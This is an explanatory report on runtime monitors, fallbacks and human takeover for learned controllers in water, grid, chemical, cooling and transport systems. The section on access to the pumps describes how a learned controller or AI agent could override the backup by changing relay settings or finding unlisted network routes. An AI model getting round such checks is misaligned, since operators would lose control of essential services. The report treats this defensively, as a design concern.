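The 95 per cent margins on the completion rates are 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement to 73 per cent is clear. But it is weak evidence against Simplex, because the Simplex monitor in this test did not check for the faults that Tsai and Hariri introduced. The result shows that the choice of what to monitor matters. At the pumping site, for example, a controller that held the tank at 2,600 cubic metres all day would never trigger a relay set at 2,527, even though the company's resilience claim requires 3,000.

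In a smaller test of a learned driving controller, with 36 runs per method, the new monitor raised the completion rate from 28 to 75 per cent. Simplex alone gave 25 per cent. When there was no fault, the new monitor also rejected 1 to 11 per cent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. These rejection rates are uncertain because the completion rates in that part of the study are all close to multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few runs per setting.

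Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 unsuccessful runs with their monitor. The fallback had triggered in all of them, but the car still broke a driving-safety limit in 24. Detection was late or absent in only nine. The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. In Simplex terms, either the car had left the recoverable set or nobody had established one for that fallback.

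*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a simulated power grid. A shield predicted the effect of each proposed action one step ahead and blocked any that would overload a line. In 20 runs with forced line outages, an unprotected learned controller lasted an average of 50 out of 200 steps. With the shield it lasted 158, but peak line loading still averaged 1.14 times the limit. A two-level learned controller with the shield lasted all 200 steps, and its peak loading averaged 0.85 times the limit.

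The shield could exceed the limit because it could block an action without having a safe alternative. According to the paper's appendix, it replaced a blocked action with no action, which may allow an overload to continue after a line outage. However, the experiment is weak evidence for the two-level design. The paper is a single-author draft that still has placeholder text for its figures. On a larger grid, the unprotected controller also lasted all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the two-level controller with a stricter filter.

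Jäger and colleagues came closer to real equipment by testing their method first in simulation and then on a physical path-following robot. The main controller was trained to imitate examples. They report that the system stayed safe when they introduced faults. But such a robot is much easier to protect than a grid, and none of these experiments shows how runtime assurance would perform at a working utility. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting response times, false alarms, safety margins, completed tasks and successful recoveries, which would make such trials easier to compare.

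### Sensors, timing and access to the pumps

Runtime assurance fails if the monitor receives the same false information as the learned controller. *Towards Safe World Models* gives the example of a filter that shares a corrupted camera feed with the planner it checks. At the pumping site, a stuck level sensor would mislead both a barrier filter and the relay. The second sensor the company fits should therefore differ from the first in more than its make. *Synergistic Simplex* recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, such as a pressure gauge at the base of the tank and an ultrasonic device above the water.

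The company must then decide what to do when the two sensors disagree. If the relay acts on the lower reading, a dangerous failure requires both sensors to read too high, but a falsely low reading from either one causes a needless switch. If it acts on the higher reading, needless switches are less likely, but one sensor reading too high can prevent a necessary switch. With three sensors, the relay can use the middle reading, which tolerates one sensor reading too high or too low. The software that processes the readings must also be separate. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which an Airbus A330 had a faulty method for removing spikes from its angle-of-attack data and no diverse backup for that software.

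Crenshaw used a Simplex design to intervene when sensor readings were uncertain. Model cars in her laboratory had been colliding, partly because a camera system located them incorrectly. The design she added reported a confidence level for each position, and the cars stopped when confidence was low. The system then reported positions correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. Stopping would be harder to use as a safe response in a water supply.

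Detection must also be fast relative to the physical process. At the start of the peak, the relay's spare 473 cubic metres cover a delay of about 23 minutes caused by a frozen reading or a lost signal. In the driving study, the vehicle completed 52 per cent of missions with a monitor that predicted one step ahead and 72 per cent with one that predicted four steps ahead. Predicting further ahead gives the backup more time to act, but only if the prediction is accurate.

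The monitor must also be able to enforce its decision. On the A340, the system had selected the fuel-control computer it rated healthier, and that computer generated correct commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them to the fuel pumps over the data connection. A test of the pumping site's backup should therefore measure water entering the tank rather than rely on a command log, which would have looked normal on the aircraft.

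The learned controller must also lose its access when the backup takes over. If it can still write to the motor drives over the plant network, the pumps may receive contradictory commands. If it can change the relay's setting, it can prevent the switch altogether. A supplier's remote connection or a maintenance laptop may provide another route. Such routes are harder to rule out if a general-purpose AI agent has access to the network, because it may find one that nobody listed. Prompts are not enforceable constraints on such an agent, as Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) point out in an article also titled *Assured Autonomy*.

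To test this, the company's engineers can put the backup in charge with the tank full, send commands from the learned controller's computer and every other device on the network, and check that the pumps and the relay ignore them. This test covers only the devices and connections that the engineers know about. A physical switch that disconnects the learned controller's output from the motor drives gives stronger protection, if the drives accept commands from nowhere else. The company would need to repeat the test whenever the network changes, even if the controller, the monitor and the backup stay the same.

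## What can a system fall back to when stopping is itself harmful?

A fallback is what a system does when its normal control becomes unreliable, such as using the backup controller at the pumping site. Many machines have the simpler fallback of stopping, which is nearly always right for a circular saw. It is a poor fallback for an essential service, because stopping may hurt the people who depend on it.

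### Types of fallback state

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a state that causes no harm, usually by cutting off energy. On a train, for example, air pressure or an electric current holds the emergency brake off, so a burst hose or a cut wire stops the train.

A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a fault, at least until something else can take over. This normally requires duplicate parts. The term means little unless the supplier states how many faults the system can survive. For example, a controller with one spare may keep working after the first fault but then have no protection against a second.

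A degraded mode is a planned way of running a system at a reduced level of service that the operator can sustain. For example, a hospital on its emergency generator might postpone routine surgery and keep intensive care open for days.

For automated vehicles, the fallback is called a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering society whose vocabulary most of that industry uses, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The remaining risk depends heavily on where the vehicle stops. A car can be stable and stopped on the hard shoulder or in the middle lane of a motorway, but it is more likely to be hit in the middle lane. Driverless taxis that halted in traffic have also blocked city streets.

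Several of these terms can apply to one installation, depending on where the system boundary is drawn. The pumping site's control equipment is not fail-operational, because pumping may stop for 15 minutes while the backup starts. The tank maintains the water supply during that time, so the supply is fail-operational. The site then runs in a degraded mode, because the backup cannot meet peak demand. A buyer who sees "fail-operational" in a brochure should therefore ask whether it describes the controller or the service.

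Individual devices need fallback states too. If a control valve loses its signal, a spring can close it, which suits a fuel line, or open it, which suits a cooling-water line. Other valves stay where they are. Engineers can set a pump's motor drive to stop, hold its last speed or run at a preset speed when it no longer receives commands.

The effect of holding the last speed depends on what that speed was. If the pumps were delivering 1,000 cubic metres an hour when the peak began, the tank would lose 200 cubic metres in the first 20 minutes instead of 533. If the learned controller had switched them off to wait for cheaper electricity, holding that command would be no better than a stop. If it had been filling the tank at 1,600 an hour against a demand of 1,000, a tank that already held 5,000 cubic metres would overflow after 100 minutes. A preset speed of 1,200 an hour avoids both the rapid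 emptying and the rapid filling. The company still claims no credit for it in its assurance case, because the fault might be in the drive.

### When stopping does harm

A stopped train is usually safe because it can't run into anything, and signals keep other trains away. But a train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it carries on to the next station, where passengers can get out. Even without a fire, a carriage with no ventilation on a hot day becomes dangerous after a while, and passengers who force the doors may walk onto an electrified track. So a stop is safe only for a limited time, and the railway needs a plan to move the train or get the passengers out before that time runs out.

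A stopped pump harms customers once the tank is empty. The act of stopping can also damage the main. When flowing water halts abruptly, the pressure changes by

Δ*p* = *ρcv*,

where *ρ* is the density of water, *c* is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and *v* is the change in flow speed. With a wave speed of 1,000 metres a second, halting a flow of one metre a second produces a surge of about 10 bar, which may be more than the pipe's normal pressure. Engineers limit the surge by slowing the pumps over much longer than the wave takes to travel the pipe and back, which is 10 seconds for a main 5 kilometres long. They also fit air vessels, which absorb part of the surge if a power cut makes a gradual stop impossible.

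A power grid can't stop safely the way a car can park. Generation and demand must match from second to second, so if the software that balances them stops, a person or another system has to take over. A blackout is stable, but it cuts off the power that nearly every other service relies on. The US research organisation RAND warns that an AI system could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster, so the operator might have to withdraw it just when the grid has the least spare capacity.

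A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat, about 6 per cent of full power at first and roughly half a per cent a day later. In a reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts, that half per cent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away 24 tonnes of water an hour. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled the power supplies for cooling, and the fuel in three reactors melted. So although shutting down a reactor is fail-safe, its cooling must be fail-operational for a long time afterwards.

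### The timing test

A fallback is useful only if it begins soon enough. The basic test is

detection + decision + changeover < time from fault to harm.

In chemical plants, engineers call the time to harm the process safety time. The test must also allow for the time most fallbacks take to work after they begin, such as the time brakes take to slow a car. The time available for detection, decision and changeover is therefore shorter than the time to harm, sometimes by a large factor, as three worked examples show.

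Without braking, a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour) would reach a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead in 3.3 seconds. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop, so it must start braking within the first 25 metres, or 0.8 seconds. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 113 metres, so it would hit the obstacle even if a monitor triggered the brakes immediately.

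On a grid, a sudden loss of generation makes the frequency fall at a rate of

*f*Δ*P* / 2*E*,

where *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning generators. Suppose a 50-hertz grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1,000 megawatts. The frequency falls by 0.125 hertz a second. In Great Britain, relays begin to disconnect customers at 48.8 hertz, a level this grid would reach in 9.6 seconds. If reserve generators take 10 seconds to build up steadily to 1,000 megawatts, the frequency drops by a further 0.625 hertz while they do so. They must therefore start within 4.6 seconds. (This ignores the slight fall in demand that accompanies a lower frequency.)

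The tank takes much longer to run low. If pumping stops at the start of the peak with 3,000 cubic metres in the tank, the level reaches the fire reserve after 75 minutes. The backup must be running within 40 minutes, because it supplies 400 cubic metres an hour less than demand and the tank will keep draining for the rest of the peak. The site expects to have it running in 20.

| Process | Harm | Time to harm | Time for detection, decision and changeover |
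|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 108 km/h | Collision | 3.3 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Grid after losing 1,000 megawatts | Customers disconnected | 9.6 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Water tank at the start of the peak | Fire reserve in use | 75 minutes | 40 minutes |

An operator can telephone a colleague during the tank's 40 minutes. In the other two cases the whole sequence has to be automatic.

Most of the margin depends on choices that people or software made before the fault. A longer gap between cars or a fuller tank gives more time. On a grid, the stored energy falls when solar panels replace heavy rotating generators, unless the operator compensates. With half the stored energy, the reserve in the example would be too slow even if it started at once, because the frequency would drop by 1.25 hertz while its output built up. A battery that reached full output in one second would still have more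 than four seconds to spare. An autonomous controller can use up this margin to save money, so something other than the controller has to set the limits on gap, tank level and reserve.

### A learned controller at a chemical plant

Learned controllers already run a few industrial processes, and most public information about them comes from the companies that built or bought them. In one of the better-documented cases, the control-equipment maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR jointly announced that Yokogawa's software had controlled part of a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for 35 consecutive days (Yokogawa, 2022). The software learned in a simulator through reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and error.

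The learned controller sets only two valves on one distillation column, to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The plant separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. In interviews in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff put the controller's working range at 5 per cent either side of the target level. That range is a control target, while the hard limits come from interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment that the plant already had.

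The companies gave the controller authority in stages. They checked its decisions against past operating data and then against live data, while operators entered its recommended settings by hand. They connected it to the valves only after these steps.

The staff describe a simple fallback in which they stop the AI and return to the normal control system. Yokogawa says it chose these two valves for the trial because conventional automation had never managed them, so returning to normal here means that an experienced operator adjusts them by hand. That was a strong fallback in 2022, when operators had been doing the job every day, but it will weaken if they stop practising.

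Several operators were also unsure whether they could stop the AI. During the 35 days, they telephoned a member of the production team to ask, because the AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to intervene but apparently did not feel free to do so. In the timing test, a call for permission adds to the decision time. A slow distillation column may allow for that, but a plant should decide before the controller goes live whether operators need permission to stop it.

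In a later announcement with ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, Yokogawa (2023) claimed that the controller used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. This figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's consumption. The companies also observed no problems over almost a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Plant staff put the controller's reliability at 100 per cent.

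A year without trouble is good evidence that the controller can handle seasonal changes. But by the failure-free testing rule, 8,760 hours only support a claim of at most about one failure per 2,900 hours, or three a year. Those hours may also cover more than one version of the controller. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, but according to Yokogawa's later account, a new, more stable version started work in April 2022. If the later account is right, the original 840 hours do not count towards the new version.

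Yokogawa has since applied the method to a larger process, the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. A liquid called amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the gas, and steam then drives them out of the liquid. Several learned controllers run this process together. Yokogawa (2025) describes a similar path of simulator training, evaluation and introduction in three phases. The system relies on the plant's existing safety functions, and Yokogawa mentions no separate backup controller. The company reports that, in initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way when it reported these figures, and no independent body has confirmed them.

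The consequences of a fallback are more serious at Fadhili. A distillation column that produces poor butadiene for an hour wastes material, whereas a gas plant that cannot remove hydrogen sulphide cannot supply its customers and has to cut production or burn the gas off. Even if existing safety functions protect the equipment and staff, the gas supply may still be interrupted.

### Cooling at Google and in commercial buildings

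In 2018, Google gave software direct control of the cooling in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It rejects actions whose predicted effects are too uncertain. It then chooses the action that should use the least energy within the safety constraints and sends it from the cloud to the data centre.

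The cloud software checks each action against a list of hard limits that the data-centre operators wrote, and the local control system checks it again against its own constraints. The second check guards against faults in the cloud or in transit that corrupt a command after it has passed the first. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result.

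If the AI violates a safety constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the site then runs on its conventional rules. This arrangement is stronger than the one at Yokkaichi because no operator has to adjust each device. The fallback also has to be local, because a controller that reads its sensors every five minutes may need almost that long to notice a fault, and a densely packed server room can overheat within minutes of losing its cooling.

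Gamble and Gao claimed average savings of about 30 per cent in energy per unit of cooling, compared with the sites' historical performance, when the system had been in place for only months. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. It is also uncertain whether the system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out of the confirmed cases for lack of a public primary source. The fallback would work the same way in either case, since neither the local check nor the conventional rules depend on how the AI chooses its actions.

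*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related trial with more careful measurement. It tested a learned controller on the chilled-water plants of a university and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller switched equipment on and off and chose target values, such as water temperatures. It had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions at all times and 24 constraints on their predicted effects most of the time. The building's own management system could alter an unsafe command before it reached the equipment.

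The team altered that management system so that it could switch safely between the learned controller and the existing rules. To compare the two fairly, they alternated them every day for three months at each site, and found savings of 9 and 13 per cent. The fallback therefore took over every other day in ordinary working conditions, without anyone treating it as an emergency, which is more use than most backup systems get. A similar schedule at the pumping company would start the fallback about 180 times a year at each site, instead of 12.

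However, the analysis leaves out the two hours after each handover, because one controller's effects carry over into the next one's turn. That is reasonable for a study of energy, but those hours matter most for judging a fallback.

In the same trial, the savings were smallest in hot weather and under heavy load, when the plant was near its maximum capacity and there were few ways to run it differently. Falling back at such times would therefore lose little efficiency. However, the learned controller had come to correct internally for some poorly calibrated sensors. Conventional rules would receive the uncorrected readings, so a building could run well for months under the learned controller and badly as soon as it fell back. Someone has to keep the sensors accurate for the backup, even when the main controller can correct for their errors.

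Luo and colleagues also found that the constraints sometimes conflicted and left no permissible action. The existing controller then takes over, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. But if the constraints describe real limits of the building, the existing controller cannot satisfy them either. In this trial, the usual remedy was to work out with the facility manager which constraints were necessary.

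### A driverless metro

Copenhagen's metro has run without drivers since it opened in 2002, and its design is typical of such systems. One part of the software drives the trains, including stopping at platforms and operating the doors. A separate protection system enforces speed limits and the minimum distance between trains, and applies the emergency brake if the driving software breaks either limit. A third part manages the timetable. The metro's long record is better evidence for keeping protection separate from driving than it is about learned controllers, for which it is weak evidence because engineers wrote the rules for all three parts.

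A driverless metro's immediate fallback is to stop. Control room staff can hold trains and speak to passengers, and stewards can drive a train by hand in an emergency. This fallback works because nobody else uses the track, the signalling keeps the next train away, and a steward can usually reach a stranded train. A driverless car that stops has none of these protections.

### Protection that does not depend on the controller

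All these fallbacks have devices behind them that limit what any controller can do. In a simple relief valve, a spring holds a disc against an opening in a pipe or vessel. If the disc has an area of 50 square centimetres and the spring pushes with 5,000 newtons, the valve opens when the pressure passes 10 bar, whether a software fault, an attacker or an operator's mistake caused the rise.

A mechanical stop, such as a metal block, can prevent a cooling-water valve from closing beyond 20 per cent, so that some water flows whatever the controller commands. The dimensions of equipment can also set physical limits. A centrifugal pump's size and top speed limit the pressure it can produce, and if the main can withstand that pressure, no steady pump command will burst it. At the pumping site, an overflow pipe that can carry the pumps' full output protects the tank if the controller never stops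 filling it.

Protective relays do this job for electrical equipment. They measure current, voltage or frequency and open a circuit breaker when the value crosses a limit. Older relays are electromechanical, but most new ones are small computers, so they are independent of the main controller only if it cannot change their settings. The same condition applies to any "hardware" protection with a network connection.

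Relays can also preserve part of a service by disconnecting the rest. On 9 August 2019, Great Britain lost several sources of generation within moments of a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and relays disconnected about a million customers while the rest of the country kept its supply. Engineers had decided years earlier which circuits to disconnect first, so no one made that decision on the day.

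Physical devices fail too. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve opened correctly but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the command to close had been sent. Part of the reactor core melted. A device also gives less protection than it was designed to give if nobody has tested it for years or if a maintenance crew has isolated it with another valve.

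Essential services face a more basic limit, because most of these devices prevent an excess, such as too much pressure, speed or current, and very few can make up for a shortage. A relief valve can keep the pumping site's main from bursting but cannot put water into the tank. The exceptions rely on energy stored in advance. A tank on a hill supplies a town by gravity, and some newer reactors have water above the core that flows down without pumps. Such stores are simple and dependable, but they run out. A full tank at the pumping site lasts five hours, which is the longest the company can count on supplying water without any working controller.

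### Returning to normal control

A system should usually enter its fallback automatically but leave it only with a person's approval. This follows from the timing test, because a fault may leave only seconds to act, whereas a site on a sustainable backup can wait. The pumping company has seven days, so it loses little by using a latching relay, which keeps the backup in control until someone resets the relay.

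The person who authorises the return needs to see everything it could affect. After the British power cut in 2019, the frequency was back to normal in about five minutes. Local network operators still waited for the national control room's go-ahead before reconnecting customers, because adding demand too early could have pushed the frequency down again. Everyone had power again within about 45 minutes. At the pumping site, the shift manager knows the tank level and the demand, while the engineer responsible for the assurance case knows whether its claims still hold. Requiring both to agree would be sensible. The supplier can advise, but it has an interest in showing that its product is back in service.

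Before they agree, they need to know that the cause has gone, and normal readings are poor evidence of that. Suppose the learned controller let the tank run low because it misjudged demand on public holidays. Once the backup has refilled the tank and the holiday is over, every instrument reads normally, but the fault remains. Engineers should feed the recorded inputs back into the controller on a separate computer, reproduce the bad commands, and show that the correction changes them. If they cannot reproduce the fault, the company could return to an earlier version of the model. Staff at Yokkaichi will go back to their current model if the next one disappoints. Returning to an earlier version protects against a mistake introduced in the latest one, but not against an error in a simulator used to train both versions.

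Switching from the backup to the learned controller can itself cause problems. If the backup is pumping 1,200 cubic metres an hour and the learned controller's first command is 400, the sudden drop sends a pressure surge down the main. Control engineers avoid this with a "bumpless" transfer, in which the incoming controller starts from the present pump speed and moves gradually to its own setting. The best time to switch is just after the peak, as with a planned withdrawal of the learned controller.

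Without further rules, the site could switch repeatedly between the learned controller and the backup. Suppose the controller still had its fault, and the site returned to it automatically as soon as the tank reached 3,000 cubic metres, the level at which the relay trips. The relay would trip again almost at once. Outside the peak, the backup needs 90 minutes to start and replace the water lost in the meantime, so it would start 16 times a day. If one start in 100 fails, the site would have a failed start about every six days.

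With the return level raised to 4,000 cubic metres, the backup needs over six hours to refill the tank, and even with the pumps off, the faulty controller takes another hour to draw it down to 3,000. That still means about three starts a day and one failed start roughly every month, which is too many. A gap between the two levels only slows the cycle, so the company also needs to limit the number of automatic returns. For example, it might allow one after a confirmed false alarm, and lock the site on the backup if the relay trips again within 24 hours.

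A lock can be too strict. When the frequency of the British grid fell in 2019, protective systems shut down a number of electric trains around London. Drivers could restart some of them, but others stayed locked until a technician arrived, and passengers waited for hours on trains that had nothing wrong with them. The designers had reason to require an expert's inspection after an electrical fault, but they had not allowed for a disturbance that came from outside the train and ended within minutes. The pumping company should check how long a reset would take at night, with the nearest authorised engineer an hour's drive away, and whether the backup and the tank can cover that time.

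## Can people take over a system they no longer run?

Many fallbacks ultimately depend on a person. Operators at Yokkaichi go back to adjusting two valves by hand, and metro stewards drive stranded trains. The pumping company does not count on human intervention in the first seven days, but somebody has to run the pumps if the backup fails to start. Whether a person can take over depends on how much time, information and recent practice they have.

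### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more it may depend on its human operator. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. Automation also takes away the daily work through which operators learned to deal with such tasks.

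An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new output smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. These skills fade with disuse, so an expert who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may perform like a novice. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which demands more skill than ordinary operation.

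Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their staff had learned as manual operators, and that later generations would lack them. Most of those staff have since retired.

An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without that picture.

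Having operators watch the automation does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Automatic alarms are therefore needed to detect faults, and someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. At the pumping site, a learned controller might respond to a leaking main by pumping harder, and the tank level would look normal until the pumps reached their limit.

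Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Her short discussion paper reports no experiment of her own, so the argument needs support from other studies.

### Approval, veto and takeover

Approving actions beforehand, supervising with a veto and taking over after a failure make different demands on a person.

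| Role | Time | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The process must be able to wait for an answer | The proposed action, its likely effect and the alternatives | Judging a plan, which is easier for someone who has made such plans |
| Veto | The person must notice the problem and act while recovery is still possible | The current state, the controller's intention and what normal looks like | Recognising odd behaviour, and feeling free to intervene |
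| Takeover | Travel, orientation and action must all fit before the harm | Readings that do not depend on the failed system | Diagnosis and hand control, often in bad conditions |

At the pumping company, approving all 72,000 daily decisions at 30 seconds each would take 600 hours, or 25 people on duty around the clock. If the controller instead proposed an hourly plan for each site, and each plan took two minutes to review, two people on duty could manage. But their approval might be a weak check. As Bainbridge points out, a computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company installed the controller because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear basis for overruling it.

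A veto has to come in time. If the pumps stop at the start of the peak, the company has 25 minutes to notice and trigger the backup. One supervisor checking all 50 sites in that time would have 30 seconds for each and no breaks. The supervisor's attention would lapse long before the end of the shift, so the company needs the automatic monitor even if it employs a supervisor.

Takeover is the hardest step to fit into the time available. Suppose a technician at the site can run the pumps by hand at the backup's rate. With 3,000 cubic metres in the tank, the backup's time limit also applies to hand pumping. That limit is 40 minutes at the start of the peak and two hours if the peak is at least eight hours away. A technician who sets out when the monitor detects the fault, drives for an hour, spends 15 minutes assessing the situation and takes 5 more to start the pumps will have water flowing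 after 85 minutes. To protect the fire reserve, the tank would have to hold 3,900 cubic metres at the start of the peak, or 4,200 if the technician set out only after seeing whether the backup had started.

### What pilots forget

Some of the best evidence on skill loss comes from aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers varied the amount of automation, scored the pilots' errors, and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about.

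The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. When the pilots flew the arrival without automation, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 occasions and missed the assigned speed on 7, compared with 0 and 4 with the autopilot on. The researchers found no significant effect of automation on errors during the arrival.

The pilots did much worse on tasks that required thinking. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. All except one could tune the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

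Casner and colleagues also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the warnings. The pilots nearly always remarked that something was wrong, but they often failed to work out what. When one altimeter gave false readings, all five pilots who did not check the others strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better, possibly because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

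The study had no comparison group and no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues describe a more direct test. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training pilots to proficiency, stopping them from flying for four months and then testing them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and similar skills had deteriorated significantly.

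*Flying the Needles* (2016) gives more reason for concern about hand-eye skills. It had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, and their accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice and training. Both results may be right, because Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, such as missing a target speed by more than 10 knots, so a pilot could lose some precision and still pass. The larger study grouped pilots by rank and by whether they flew short-haul or long-haul, so the groups may have differed in more than practice.

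Attention may be part of the explanation. In the 747 study, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 per cent of the time when they flew by hand without aids. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The study had only 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It may also arise because weaker pilots are more inclined to let their minds wander.

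These results suggest that a technician at the pumping site will probably remember how to work the pump controls, but is more likely to miss that the level sensor is giving false readings or forget that the peak starts in an hour. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments took place in a control room.

### Trains and cars

The evidence from rail is weaker. *Influence of Multi-Modal Warning Interface on Takeover Efficiency of Autonomous High-Speed Train* reports an experiment on how warnings affect takeover, but none of the participants was a professional high-speed train driver. They drove for 20 minutes and were told to stay focused, whereas real drives usually last an hour or more. The experiment may help designers compare warnings, but it provides little evidence of how a tired professional would respond.

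Studies of car drivers are more common. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people drove a simulated car whose automation reached its limit on a bend. All of them crossed into the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to react by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. In a second scenario, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override the braking with the accelerator, even though half of the group had read a manual-style explanation.

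Drivers' reaction times do not apply to operators at a waterworks. Drivers can see the road, sit at the controls and usually still drive by hand on other days. A plant operator has only instrument readings, may be miles from the pumps and may not have run them for a year. But the operator has much longer to respond. The driver in *Highly automated driving* had eight seconds to take over. Drivers woken from sleep in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* had 30 seconds before the car stopped. A technician woken by a telephone call has longer, but the water supply must keep running in the meantime.

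Some lessons probably transfer. People need time to reach the controls, even when they are centimetres away, and a written explanation does not ensure that people can override a machine. At Yokkaichi, too, operators who had the power to stop the AI phoned to ask whether they could.

### The Ukrainian grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control software of three electricity distribution companies in Ukraine. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), an Idaho National Laboratory case study, reports that the attack affected more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, describe operators watching cursors move across their screens as the intruders opened circuit breakers and changed passwords.

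The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. They wiped computers, interfered with backup power supplies and ruined devices that linked control rooms to substations, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by E-ISAC, an electricity-industry body, and SANS, a security training company. The attackers also made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers could not report outages.

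After the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, E&E News reported. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, give much of the credit to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually.

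The companies then had to keep working by hand. They were without their automation for almost a year, according to Lee and Conway, so a plan for manual operation that covered only the first night would have been far too short.

This is strong evidence that people can restore a service without their usual tools if they have the staff, equipment and practice. It is weaker evidence about autonomous systems, because the Ukrainian operators already made the decisions every day and the software only carried out their commands remotely. They did not have to take back decisions that a learned controller had made for years. The outage was also fairly short, and it happened on an unusually mild day in areas accustomed to power cuts. SANS warned at the time that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way.

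### When a documented fallback is not a control

Many written plans assume that people can take over, as the Ukrainian crews could. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) sets a general test for this assumption: "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". By this test, human oversight counts only if the fallback has staff who can still work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep it usable. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" where a firm has closed down the manual process or let it deteriorate.

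Shelby, writing about British financial firms, gives the example of a firm that uses an AI assistant to answer customers and keeps a staffed contact centre in reserve. The firm may gradually cut staff until the centre can no longer handle the calls. The manual may stay the same, so an assessor who reads only the manual will miss the change. Shelby also warns that an AI system may keep answering on time while its answers get worse, so people may not realise that they should switch to the fallback.

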